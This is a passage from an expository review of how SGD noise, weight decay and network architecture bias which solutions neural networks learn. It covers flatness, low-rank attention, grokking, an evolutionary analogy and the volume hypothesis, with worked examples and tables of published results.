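which is smallest when a⁴ = λ. The stretch is the fourth root of the noise variance, so a direction with 16 times the noise variance of another gets twice the stretch. The average over five runs followed this law closely, and the runs differed from one another by less than the size of the plotted points. (Weight decay changes the stretches, as the next section explains.)

The theory also predicts that in deeper networks, only the first and last layers reflect the differences in noise, while the layers between them stretch every direction equally. Networks with three, four and five layers matched this prediction.

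Changing how the network represents its weights had a much larger effect. Arditi and colleagues replaced each correction matrix with a product of two matrices, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. The gradient for each factor is then proportional to the other factor. If both factors are zero, every per-example gradient is zero, so the noise vanishes. On the minimum-loss manifold this happens only when all the corrections are zero, and the theory predicts that training collapses to that point.

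Both kinds of network started with the same nonzero corrections and trained for 800,000 steps without weight decay. The size of the corrections' contribution, relative to the input, was then as follows:

| Form of the correction | Equal label noise | Unequal label noise |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 0.915 | 1.203 |
| Product of two matrices | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| One matrix, with ReLU | 0.868 | 0.805 |
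| Product of two matrices, with ReLU | 0.0028 | 0.0030 |

The numbers are averages over six runs. The data noise was the same for both forms, so whether the corrections persisted depended on how the network was built. The ReLU results also suggest that the theory may apply beyond the linear layers covered by its derivation.

The predictions failed in a test with two inputs and two outputs, where both the inputs and the label noise varied more along one axis than the other. When the two sets of axes were aligned, the first layer came close to the predicted result. When they were at 45 degrees to each other (so that the covariance matrices did not commute), the discrepancy from the prediction was larger, and it grew as the variances became more unequal. Reducing the step size from 0.02 to 0.005, with proportionately longer training, did not remove the discrepancy, so large steps are unlikely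 to explain it. The entropic loss is therefore incomplete even for a two-layer linear network. Arditi and colleagues say they do not yet know when minimizing the entropic loss predicts where SGD will end. Their experiments also used fresh examples at every step, a constant step size and plain SGD, which is not how most large networks are trained.

### Does SGD seek flat solutions?

Researchers have often said that SGD finds flat solutions and that flatness explains why trained networks do well on new data. In example B, minibatch noise does lead to the flattest point. The sum of the curvatures is 2(w1² + w2²), half the average squared gradient, so reducing one reduces the other.

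*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a network has several outputs, the solution with the least minibatch noise can be sharper than necessary. Sharpness counts every output's sensitivity to the weights equally, while minibatch noise depends more on the outputs with noisier labels. Making one of these noisier outputs less sensitive can therefore reduce the total noise, even if a less noisy output becomes so much more sensitive that sharpness increases.

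They solved this case exactly for deep linear networks, assuming that SGD minimizes the entropic loss with very small steps. SGD then ends at the flattest solution if and only if the label noise is equally strong and independent across outputs. Suppose a network with two outputs should return its inputs unchanged, and the label noise has a standard deviation of 1 in one output and 10 in the other. By their formula, SGD selects a solution 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest one if the network has two layers, and about 3 times as sharp if it has very many. More uneven noise can raise the ratio without limit.

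Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier proofs about label noise concerned networks with a single output, where the noise cannot be uneven. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The new model also helps explain why experiments on sharpness have seemed to conflict. In the model, the final sharpness does not depend on the starting weights, so sharpness rises during training if the start was flatter than the end and falls if the start was sharper. A fall in sharpness in one experiment therefore does not show that SGD generally leads to flatter solutions.

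In experiments with several kinds of network, including transformers (the design behind most language models), more uneven label noise generally led to sharper solutions. To test the cause more directly, Xu and colleagues switched from minibatches to the full dataset partway through training a linear network, and the sharpness stopped rising. Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, but it can still increase sharpness when the loss surface slopes towards sharper regions. Xu and colleagues suggest that uneven noise might also lead language models to sharper solutions, since some words are much easier to predict than others. They have not shown that uneven noise is a major cause of sharpness in these models, and their theory does not cover large step sizes.

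Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, find that using momentum in SGD adds another penalty on the variance of the per-example gradients. In Adam, the effect depends on the batch size and on how far back its two running averages reach, one over past gradients and the other over their squares. Lengthening the average of squares strengthens a push towards sharper regions when batches are large, but can counteract that push when they are small. Experiments on language models supported these predictions qualitatively.

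Networks that compute the same function can also differ in sharpness. In example B, the points (1, 1) and (10, 1/10) give the same output for every input, but their sharpness values are 4 and 200. Sharpness therefore cannot by itself explain how well a network handles new data. However, Cattaneo and Shigida cite evidence that a language model's sharpness after its first stage of training is related to how much rounding its weights damages it and how much it forgets in later training.

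These results weaken the comparison between flat solutions and robust genotypes. Large populations gather at robust genotypes because fewer of those genotypes' mutant offspring die. SGD instead moves towards weights with weaker gradient noise, and these are robust only in some cases.

### How much the noise matters in long training runs

Systematic motion along the minimum-loss manifold is slow. In example B, it takes time proportional to B/η², the batch size divided by the square of the step size. With batches of 1,000 examples and a step size of 0.001, halving the imbalance would take about 170 million steps. This number is not an estimate for any real system, because real networks have different constants and adaptive optimizers follow other rules. But a bias that determines the outcome of a small experiment after millions of steps may have little effect on a large network that trains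 with large batches and stops much sooner.

Corlouer and colleagues found that minibatch noise did not change the main course of learning in deep linear networks. Starting from small weights, both SGD and full-batch gradient descent learned the strongest patterns in the data first, though noise made each stage take longer. Without label noise, their theory predicted that each pattern would reach the same final strength as in training without minibatch noise. With label noise, the strengths kept fluctuating around their targets.

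Nikhil Vyas and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks and transformers on fresh data at every step. Runs that switched from high to low noise partway through converged to the same solution as runs with low noise throughout. This is evidence against a large effect of noise on what such networks learn, but it is weaker evidence about how they arrange their weights. In the identity task, networks with very different layers had almost the same loss, so comparing losses would have missed the differences that noise produced.

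## How weight decay shrinks weights that the data do not constrain

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of the training data, so it can move the weights of example A along the line of solutions, which minibatch noise cannot do. Developers routinely use weight decay when they train language models.

### The decay rule and its half-life

With weight decay of strength λ, a step of gradient descent becomes

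new weight = old weight − η × gradient − η × λ × old weight.

If the gradient is zero, each step multiplies the weight by (1 − ηλ). After n steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ⁿ of the weight remains, so the weight halves about every 0.693/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the half-life is about 23,000 steps, and 5% of the weight remains after 100,000 steps. If the step size changes during training, the total shrinkage depends on λ times the sum of the step sizes.

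*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for language models. These models are usually trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights separately from the gradient step, so Adam's rescaling of the gradients does not change the half-life.

An older method adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss. This gives the same rule for plain gradient descent, but not for gradient descent with momentum. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) shows that with momentum β, the penalty makes unconstrained weights shrink 1/(1 − β) times as fast, because momentum carries each step's pull toward zero into later steps. With β = 0.9, the half-life falls from 23,000 steps to about 2,300.

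Xu, Galanti and colleagues (2024) prove in *SGD vs GD* that in linear regression with weight decay, the part of the weights outside the span of the training inputs shrinks to zero under both SGD and full-batch gradient descent. SGD needs fewer passes through the data to remove it because it makes more updates in each pass.

### The two examples with decay

Without decay, the run of example A that starts at (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), with 2·w1 − w2 still at 5. Decay multiplies that quantity by 1 − ηλ at each step. The weights still reach the line of solutions quickly, but then they slide along it. Apart from a small shortfall in fit, they pass through these points:

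| Half-lives of decay | 2·w1 − w2 | Weights | Output for inputs 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | (3, 1) | 7 |
| 1 | 2.5 | (2, 1.5) | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 | (1.5, 1.75) | 4.75 |
| 5 | 0.16 | (1.06, 1.97) | 4.09 |

With λ = 0.1, the run settles at about (0.99, 1.98), close to the minimum-norm solution (1, 2). It does not reach that solution exactly because decay also shrinks the part of the weights that fits the data, so the output for the training example is 4.95 instead of 5.

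Decay also halves the differences between runs with different seeds every half-life, so it gradually erases the part of the result that depends on the seed in noiseless training. This does not necessarily improve the predictions. If the correct output for the inputs 2 and 1 were 7, the run above would have started with the right answer and moved away from it. Kim proves more generally that, for linear models, the error on new data can approach its final value from above or below as the unconstrained part fades.

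Kim separates unconstrained directions that affect predictions on new inputs from those that never affect any prediction. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, shrinking the weight that multiplies it changes predictions only for future images in which that pixel is not black.

In example B, decay balances the two weights. Each step multiplies the imbalance w1² − w2² by

(1 − ηλ)² − η²g²,

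where g is again the slope of the loss with respect to the product. Decay therefore keeps the imbalance shrinking even after g has reached zero. At the settings above, it halves about every 11,600 steps without any minibatch noise. A run that reaches the curve at (2, 1/2) therefore moves towards two equal weights, each slightly below 1. It stays on its branch, so the seed still determines the signs.

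### Why decay on multiplied weights favours low rank

The penalty on two weights whose product is p is smallest when each has size √|p|. It is then λ/2 × (|p| + |p|), or λ|p|, whereas the penalty on a single weight equal to p is λp²/2. As p shrinks toward zero, the pull on the single weight weakens, but the pull on the product stays constant. Decay can therefore eliminate a weakly useful product, even though it would only shrink an equally useful single weight.

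*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) works out the effect of weight decay on matrices. In its simplest case, a linear network learns several independent patterns from data, with weight decay of strength λ. If the network is a single matrix, weight decay shrinks a pattern of strength s to s/(1 + λ). If it is a product of two matrices, the strength falls to s − λ, or to zero if s is below λ. With λ = 0.3, patterns with strengths of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 end up at 0.15, 0.46 and 0.77 in the single matrix and at 0, 0.3 and 0.7 in the product. The product loses the weakest pattern, which lowers its rank by one.

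For any differentiable loss, adding weight decay on two factor matrices provably gives the same local minima as adding a penalty on the nuclear norm of their product, with the product's rank limited by the shapes of the factors. Under gradient flow, the two penalties also become equal exponentially fast, at a rate set by the decay strength λ, provided that the weights stay bounded. The preference for low rank can therefore appear long before training converges.

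Transformers contain such products in their attention layers, which control how much each word draws on the others. These layers multiply a "query" matrix by a "key" matrix and a "value" matrix by a "projection" matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million weights and varied the decay on these layers alone. Stronger decay substantially lowered rank, which they measured as the share of independent patterns needed to account for 95% of a matrix's total strength. It also lowered rank in an image-recognition transformer. In Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, matching rows of the query and key matrices were nearly equal in size, as the theory requires. This is weaker evidence because there was no version of Llama 2 without decay for comparison.

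Han and colleagues repeated the test on models with a billion weights and found a smaller effect. At the default λ of 0.1, the attention matrices kept nearly full rank. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but barely affected the value–projection product. The direction of the bias seems well established, but the bias may be slight at ordinary settings.

The same experiments showed that decay can help later training even when it does not improve the loss. In one model trained on an unusually large amount of text, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the loss on held-out text from 2.609 to 2.621. But after further training on reasoning tasks, the model trained with the higher λ did better. Han and colleagues suggest that lower rank may be part of the reason, but changing λ also changed much else in the networks.

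Decay can also favour low rank in matrices that are not part of such a product. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a matrix of rank one, so an update from a batch of B examples has rank at most B. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, point out that decay makes old updates fade exponentially, so the current weights are close to a sum of recent updates. The rank of that sum is at most B times the number of updates in it. Smaller batches, larger steps and stronger decay should all lower the rank.

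Their experiments with the image classifier ResNet-18 agreed with all three predictions. Without decay, the batch size had almost no effect on rank. Lower rank was associated with slightly better accuracy on new images. The bound is very loose, though. For a network with 10,000 units per layer, batches of six examples and an allowed approximation error of 30%, it is about 7,100. With batches of 1,000 and the half-life calculated above, it would exceed 60 million, which is too large to constrain the rank of any real layer.

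### Decay and late generalization

Some networks fit their training data perfectly, do badly on new data for a long time, and then improve sharply. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

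The network memorized the training pairs within about 1,400 steps. Over the next 8,000 steps it built a general method based on sines and cosines, but its test results stayed poor because the memorized answers still interfered. From about step 9,400 to step 14,000, the memorizing weights faded and test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The step size was 0.001 and λ was 1, which gives a half-life of about 700 steps. This last phase therefore lasted six to seven half-lives.

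Decay explains the fading because both methods produce the same outputs on the training pairs, but the general method does so with a smaller sum of squared weights. Memorization needs a larger sum because it has to store each pair. The gradient counteracts any change that worsens the training outputs, but it does not counteract replacing one method with the other. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves that in the limit of very small steps and very weak decay, training after memorization shrinks the weights while staying on the set of zero-loss solutions.

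If this is right, the delay should depend on λ. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports ten runs at each of eight decay strengths, all with a step size of 0.001:

| Decay strength λ | Runs that generalized | Average step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
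| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – |

Between λ = 0.1 and 1.0, networks generalized sooner with stronger decay, although a tenfold increase in λ cut the delay only by a factor of six. At λ = 0.01 the half-life is about 69,000 steps, so those runs may have stopped too early. At 2.0 and above, decay was strong enough to interfere with learning. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports the same pattern across a grid of 84 by 90 networks trained on modular addition. The time to generalize varied inversely with ηλ, and too much decay prevented the networks from fitting even the training data. Kim also found the predicted proportionality on modular addition.

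Later work has revised the account in two ways. First, the network may do more than discard memorized answers. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, weight decay leaves a small error on the training data after memorization, much as it holds the output at 4.95 in example A, and the network keeps forming new features that suit the task. Kim's theory treats the relevant directions as fixed, and Kim notes that this simplification made a measurable difference in the modular addition experiment.

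The second revision is that grokking may not require decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model in which late generalization occurs without it. In that model, decay can change the length of the delay or keep the network from reaching a given test result, but it does not cause the delay. Kim likewise says that the decay mechanism does not explain grokking without explicit decay. In classification, slow growth of the margin can also improve test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect. The table above therefore shows that decay controlled the timing in one kind of experiment, but grokking probably has more than one cause.

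### How evolution loses unused traits

Animals that live in dark caves often lose their eyes over many generations, and bacteria can lose the ability to digest foods that they no longer encounter. Biologists say that selection on such a trait is relaxed, because a mutation that damages the trait no longer reduces the number of offspring. They have two main explanations for why the trait is then lost.

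One explanation is that damaging mutations accumulate by chance. Once a gene has no use, a mutation that breaks it is neutral, and such mutations become fixed at the rate they arise. If one gene copy in a million breaks per generation, the chance that a population still has the working version halves about every 690,000 generations. The other explanation is that natural selection favours the loss. The trait may use energy or materials, or the mutation that destroys it may improve something else. In a population of 10,000, an advantage of 0.001 makes fixation 40 times as likely, which would cut the half-life of the working gene to about 17,000 generations, not counting the time the mutation takes to spread.

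Vaughn Cooper and Richard Lenski tried to separate these explanations in *The Population Genetics of Ecological Specialization in Evolving Escherichia coli Populations* (2000). They studied 12 populations of the bacterium that had lived on glucose for 20,000 generations and had lost some of their ability to use other foods. Several populations had evolved high mutation rates. If chance damage were the main cause, those populations should have lost more functions, but they found no significant difference. Most of the losses also happened early, when beneficial mutations were spreading quickly. Cooper and Lenski concluded that selection mattered more, favoring mutations that helped the bacteria grow on glucose but harmed their use of other foods.

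Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx reached the opposite conclusion in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs* (2014). They measured how fast bacteria from the same populations grew on each food after 50,000 generations, whereas the earlier study had relied on a test of cellular respiration. By the new measure, far fewer abilities had declined, and some had improved. The populations with high mutation rates had significantly more declines, which suggests that the cause was accumulated random damage.

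Growth measures more directly whether a bacterium can live on a food, so the later study is stronger evidence about which functions really declined. It does not rule out that selection caused some of the early losses. The two causes can also act on the same gene at different times.

Weight decay is more like selection against a trait that lowers fitness than like random damage. It pulls every weight towards zero, so it brings the unused weights of runs with different seeds closer together. Random damage would push an unused weight up as often as down, so its typical size would grow and the runs would move apart. Decay is also more reliable than selection, because genetic drift can overwhelm a small fitness disadvantage in a small population, while even a very small λ will eventually shrink a weight on which nothing else acts.

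A decaying weight only approaches zero, and new data can enlarge it again, whereas a population that has lost a gene cannot easily recover it. The weight may recover slowly if all the weights into and out of its unit have shrunk, because the gradient for the incoming weights shrinks with the outgoing weights. In ReLU units, the gradient for the outgoing weights also shrinks with the incoming weights.

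### Where decay has little effect

Weight decay shrinks large weights by a larger amount than small ones, whether or not the network uses them. Useful weights persist because the gradient pushes them back whenever shrinking them increases the loss.

This protection extends to functions that the network needs only rarely. Suppose that a weight should equal 1 and matters for a fraction f of the training examples. With squared error and plain gradient descent, the two forces balance at

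w = 2f / (2f + λ).

With λ = 0.0005, which Galanti and colleagues used in some of their experiments, a weight that matters for one example in 1,000 keeps 80% of its full value. One that matters for one example in 10,000 keeps 29%, and one that never matters shrinks to zero. Adam enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients are usually small, so it generally preserves rare functions better. A function can also survive without any examples that require it if it shares weights with functions that the network uses.

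Many networks have layers that rescale their signals to a standard size. Shrinking all the weights that feed into such a layer by the same factor leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it changes how much a later training step of a given length alters the function. This is one reason weight decay affects the course of training. Han and colleagues say that in large-scale language-model training, which often uses each text only once, decay mainly stabilizes optimization and helps it converge.

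Other biases can also hold weights away from zero. In the identity task with uneven label noise, Arditi and colleagues found that decay moved the layers only part of the way to the solution with no corrections.

Finally, decay takes many steps. Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new purpose by training it further on a smaller dataset, usually with a smaller step size. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, the half-life of an unused weight is about 690,000 steps. A run of 1,000 steps would shrink the weight by only 0.1%, so any function it supported would remain almost intact.

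## Whether the preference for simple functions comes from the optimizer or the architecture

Weight decay and minibatch noise act during training, but a network's architecture may favour some functions before training starts, because random weights do not produce all functions equally often. If most of the weight settings that fit the data produce simple functions, then even choosing among them at random would usually give a simple function. Researchers disagree about how much of the success of trained networks comes from this and how much comes from the optimizer.

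### What random weights compute

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two weights, w and b. It outputs "yes" if w·x + b is positive and "no" otherwise. For the ten inputs 1, 2, …, 10 there are 1,024 possible lists of yeses and noes, but this network can produce only 20 of them, because its output can switch at most once. If w and b both come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, 78% of random settings give the same output for all ten inputs. The other 18 lists account for the remaining 22%, and the list that switches from yes to no between 9 and 10 has a probability below 0.2%.

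This is a small case of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce functions with short descriptions far more often than complicated ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews the evidence for it in larger networks. Several groups have found that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity grows, and one found that changing a network to weaken this bias made its predictions on new data worse.

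Training data rule out some functions, but they don't change the relative odds of the rest. If P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, then the probability of f among random networks that fit the data is

P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

if f fits, and zero if it does not. Here P(data) is the total probability of all functions that fit. Statisticians call P(f) the prior and P(f | data) the posterior. If the training data for the two-weight network are "yes" at 1 and "no" at 10, nine lists fit, with a total probability of 10.9%. The list that switches between 1 and 2 accounts for 5.1%, so its posterior probability is 47%. The list that switches between 9 and 10 has a posterior probability of only 1.6%.

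The volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up far more of the weight space than those that do badly. Pakman and colleagues regard it as a consequence of simplicity bias and point out that whether a solution does well depends on the task. If the correct switch in the example were between 9 and 10, the same bias would make 98% of random solutions wrong.

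When the correct function is simple, the bias can also explain why relatively few examples are enough. If one random network in a million computes the correct function, there are effectively about a million alternatives to rule out, however many weights the network has. The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of alternatives, so learning a function that only one random network in a trillion computes would take about twice as many examples.

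### Guess and check

A direct test of the volume hypothesis is to remove the optimizer and keep the architecture. Guess and check does this by drawing random weights, discarding them if the network gets any training example wrong, and repeating until a network fits the training data.

In example A, if both weights come from a standard normal distribution, about one draw in 340 gives an output within 0.1 of the target. For the new inputs 2 and 1, the accepted networks have the same average output and spread as networks trained by gradient descent from random starting weights. Both methods leave the weights' component along the line of solutions random. Gradient descent corrects the other component, while guess and check keeps only draws in which it is already right.

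Experiments can test whether real networks behave like example A. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, a 2020 forerunner of the volume hypothesis, describes training an image classifier with 13 different optimizers, 11 of them gradient methods. All 13 trained classifiers did far better on new data than a linear model, which suggested that the shape of the loss surface mattered more than the choice of optimizer.

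*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis based on guess-and-check experiments. The experiments used LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. A network of this size can classify all the training images correctly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. Guess and check nevertheless did much better than linear models and about as well as SGD.

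However, Chiang and colleagues compared only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights. They acknowledge in slides about the work that SGD would otherwise do "much much better", because most networks found by guess and check have higher losses. If SGD does better partly because it reaches lower losses, this comparison leaves out part of the optimizer's contribution.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem. They collected 2,000 LeNets that correctly classified 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, networks trained by SGD classified 83.6% of the test images correctly, and networks found by guess and check classified 82.8% correctly. With the smaller starting weights standard in practice, accuracy with SGD rose to 96.3%. Accuracy with guess and check did not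 improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of a ReLU network by the same positive number does not change the network's classifications.

The large starting weights produced large outputs, so the loss and its gradient were close to zero as soon as all 16 images were on the right side of the boundary, and SGD in effect stopped too early. With smaller starting weights, SGD went on to increase the margin. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the data, but SGD improved almost all of them.

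Guessing between two classes gives about 50% accuracy, so the architecture accounts for roughly 33 percentage points in this experiment and SGD for another 13 or 14. The result contradicts the claim that SGD adds little, but it also shows that a random network that fits 16 images classifies far better than chance.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein next varied the size of the networks, using up to 32 training images. Widening the layers improved SGD's results but left guess and check almost unchanged. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they expect depth to help with more data.

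Chiang and colleagues reported that width improves guess and check. Peleg and Hein trace their disagreement with this result to how the loss is rescaled. Among networks with similar losses, accuracy rises with width under one rescaling and falls under another. The average accuracy of all networks that fit the data does not depend on the rescaling.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results about width and depth for a simpler problem, in which a product of weight matrices must recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements. Suppose the unknown matrix is two by two, with 2 and 4 in the top row and 3 at the bottom left. If its rank is one, the rows are proportional, so the missing number is 6.

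Guess and check draws weight matrices until their product matches the three known numbers. In a two-layer linear network of width k, each number in the product is a sum of k random terms. As k grows, the four numbers approach independent draws from a normal distribution, so matching three of them gives no information about the fourth, and guess and check does no better than a random draw that ignores the data. Alexander and colleagues prove this for linear networks and certain nonlinear ones. With normally distributed weights, any advantage over ignoring the data shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. By contrast, an earlier theorem guarantees that, given suitable measurements, gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the matrix in the two-layer linear case. At least in this case, good results on new data require something like gradient descent.

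Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others, so it is usually close to rank one. Any such product that matches 2, 4 and 3 has a fourth number close to 6. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for linear networks and a rank-one target, the probability of guess and check failing shrinks at least as fast as 1/depth. Their experiments, which used five-by-five matrices and 15 measurements, agreed with both theorems.

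The theorem on depth assumes that the target has exactly the rank that deep random networks favour, so depth helps because the bias suits the task. The theorem on width keeps the permitted training error fixed as the network widens, and it leaves open whether a stricter limit would make guess and check work at any given width. The two theorems also assume different distributions for the weights. They show that width and depth can change the answer, but not that real networks follow the same pattern.

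### From 30 training images to 600

Guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. If a random network has an even chance of classifying each image correctly, finding one that fits 32 images takes about 4.3 billion draws on average, and each additional image doubles that number.

Pakman and colleagues got further by restricting every weight to +1 or −1 and using the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which estimates how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy without listing them all. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights and sorted images into ten classes.

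The algorithm proposes flipping a few weights at a time, typically three to nine, and keeps a running estimate g of how many settings belong to each combination of accuracies. It accepts a move from combination 1 to combination 2 with probability

min(1, g₁/g₂),

so it readily moves to combinations that appear to be rare. After each step it multiplies the estimate for the current combination by a number greater than one, which makes later returns less likely. When the visits are spread about evenly, it reduces the multiplier and continues. A common combination needs a high g to keep the algorithm from returning to it too often, so the final values of g give the relative numbers of settings.

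Among the settings that fit every training image, almost all have a test accuracy close to one value, which is therefore what guess and check would almost certainly give. SGD exceeded that value by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Images and network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, basic network | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
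| Digits, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Clothing, basic network | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Clothing, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Clothing, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

SGD's advantage over random sampling fell sharply between 30 and 300 training images in every row. Between 300 and 600 images it rose in three rows, but by about one point at most, less than the variation between training runs. Full-batch gradient descent did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset, network and training-set size, so minibatch noise is unlikely to explain SGD's advantage.

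How the gap between the two methods changes with more training images also depends on the measure. On the digits, random sampling with the basic network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent when there were 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many when there were 600. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The difference in percentage points shrank on both datasets, partly because both methods made fewer errors.

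Pakman and colleagues suggest that two earlier studies reached different results because their training sets differed in size. Peleg and Hein used very few images and found a large advantage for SGD. Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated volumes with much larger training sets and found that the most common networks often did as well as or better than those from carefully tuned SGD. This explanation is plausible, but the two groups also used different networks and methods.

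It does not resolve the disagreement about width and depth, where the studies found these effects on random sampling:

| Study | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | little change | worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | worse | better |
| Pakman and colleagues | slightly better in most cases | mixed |

### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

Guess and check samples networks exactly from the posterior. The idea that SGD does so approximately predates the volume hypothesis. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which approaches a minimum and then keeps moving around it. With suitable settings, this movement approximately samples the posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a condition for the match: the gradient noise must be equally strong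 everywhere and in all directions. Minibatch noise does not meet this condition. In example A it is zero along the line of solutions, and in example B it is weaker at (1, 1) than elsewhere on the curve.

SGD might still choose functions with about the right probabilities, even if it does not choose weights that way. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each to tell even from odd digits, using 10,000 images and stopping once it classified all of them correctly. They did this from a million random starts and recorded the labels that each trained network gave to 100 test images. They treated each list of 100 labels as a function, and there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible lists.

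Guess and check could never fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of what the network would compute if its layers were infinitely wide. They drew a million functions from it. The 913 functions that appeared in both the SGD runs and these draws accounted for 97.7% of the runs and 99.96% of the draws. A function's probability under SGD was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under the posterior. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Other architectures and optimizers, including Adam, gave broadly similar results.

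Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of the bias and the optimizer has a secondary effect. If all 10³⁰ possible lists of predictions for the 100 test images were equally likely, the chance of three or fewer errors would be about 10⁻²⁵, so the bias in the posterior is enormous. The close match between the posterior and SGD is less surprising than it may seem given the number of lists. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a list's probability is roughly a product of 100 separate probabilities. Two methods that are both accurate and tend to misclassify the same few images will therefore agree on which lists are common.

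The test images also came from the same source as the training images, so the match does not show that the two methods would agree on unusual inputs. Even on ordinary inputs, methods with similar error rates can produce different functions. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from a theoretical model of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its average error of 1.69% was between those of the other two methods, but 34% of the SGD runs produced functions that never appeared in the model's samples.

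Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process assumes infinite width and so does not describe practical networks. Mingard and colleagues used wide layers to reduce this problem, but they also cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who found larger differences when they approximated the posterior of finite-width networks.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think it "likely false" that real training samples exactly from the posterior. In a bowl-shaped region where the loss has curvature h, gradient descent for a time t shrinks the distance between runs by a factor of e^(−ht), so the runs bunch together at the bottom. Draws from a posterior would stay spread out, by an amount proportional to 1/√h. Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker claim more plausible, that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the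 region's volume, wherever in the region training ends.

Example B fits this weaker claim. Its two branches have equal volume, and from symmetric random starts SGD reaches each half the time. Within a branch, SGD with label noise moves to the balanced solution, while guess and check gives weights all along the curve. The function is the same either way.

### What remains unknown about large networks

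Scherlis and Belrose also estimated the volume around individual trained networks. They start from the trained weights, move in a random direction until the network's outputs have changed by more than a set amount, and record the distance. They repeat this for many directions and combine the distances into a volume, weighted by the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate that a random draw from that distribution would land in this region with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

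The simplest form of this method typically underestimates the volume by factors with millions of digits. The volume depends mostly on rare directions in which the weights can change a lot, and random sampling seldom finds them. Scherlis and Belrose therefore favour directions that statistics from the Adam optimizer suggest are flat. This raises the estimates, but nobody knows how close they are to the true volumes.

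They also trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights in two ways, once normally and once with an extra training goal that rewarded errors on a separate set of images. The second version still fitted the ordinary training data but did worse on new images, and by the end of training it occupied a smaller volume than the normal version. This supports the claim that solutions that do well on new data occupy larger volumes, but it doesn't show that SGD selects solutions by volume. Showing that would require measuring how many starting points lead to each solution.

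Current methods are far from able to test that claim directly in a large language model. Even with binary weights and only 600 training images, one of Pakman and colleagues' estimates took 645 hours. A language model has continuous weights and trains on far more data. It also never predicts every next word correctly, so a test would have to define how low the loss must be to count as fitting the data. The results so far do not show whether the optimizer's contribution keeps shrinking as the data grow or levels off.

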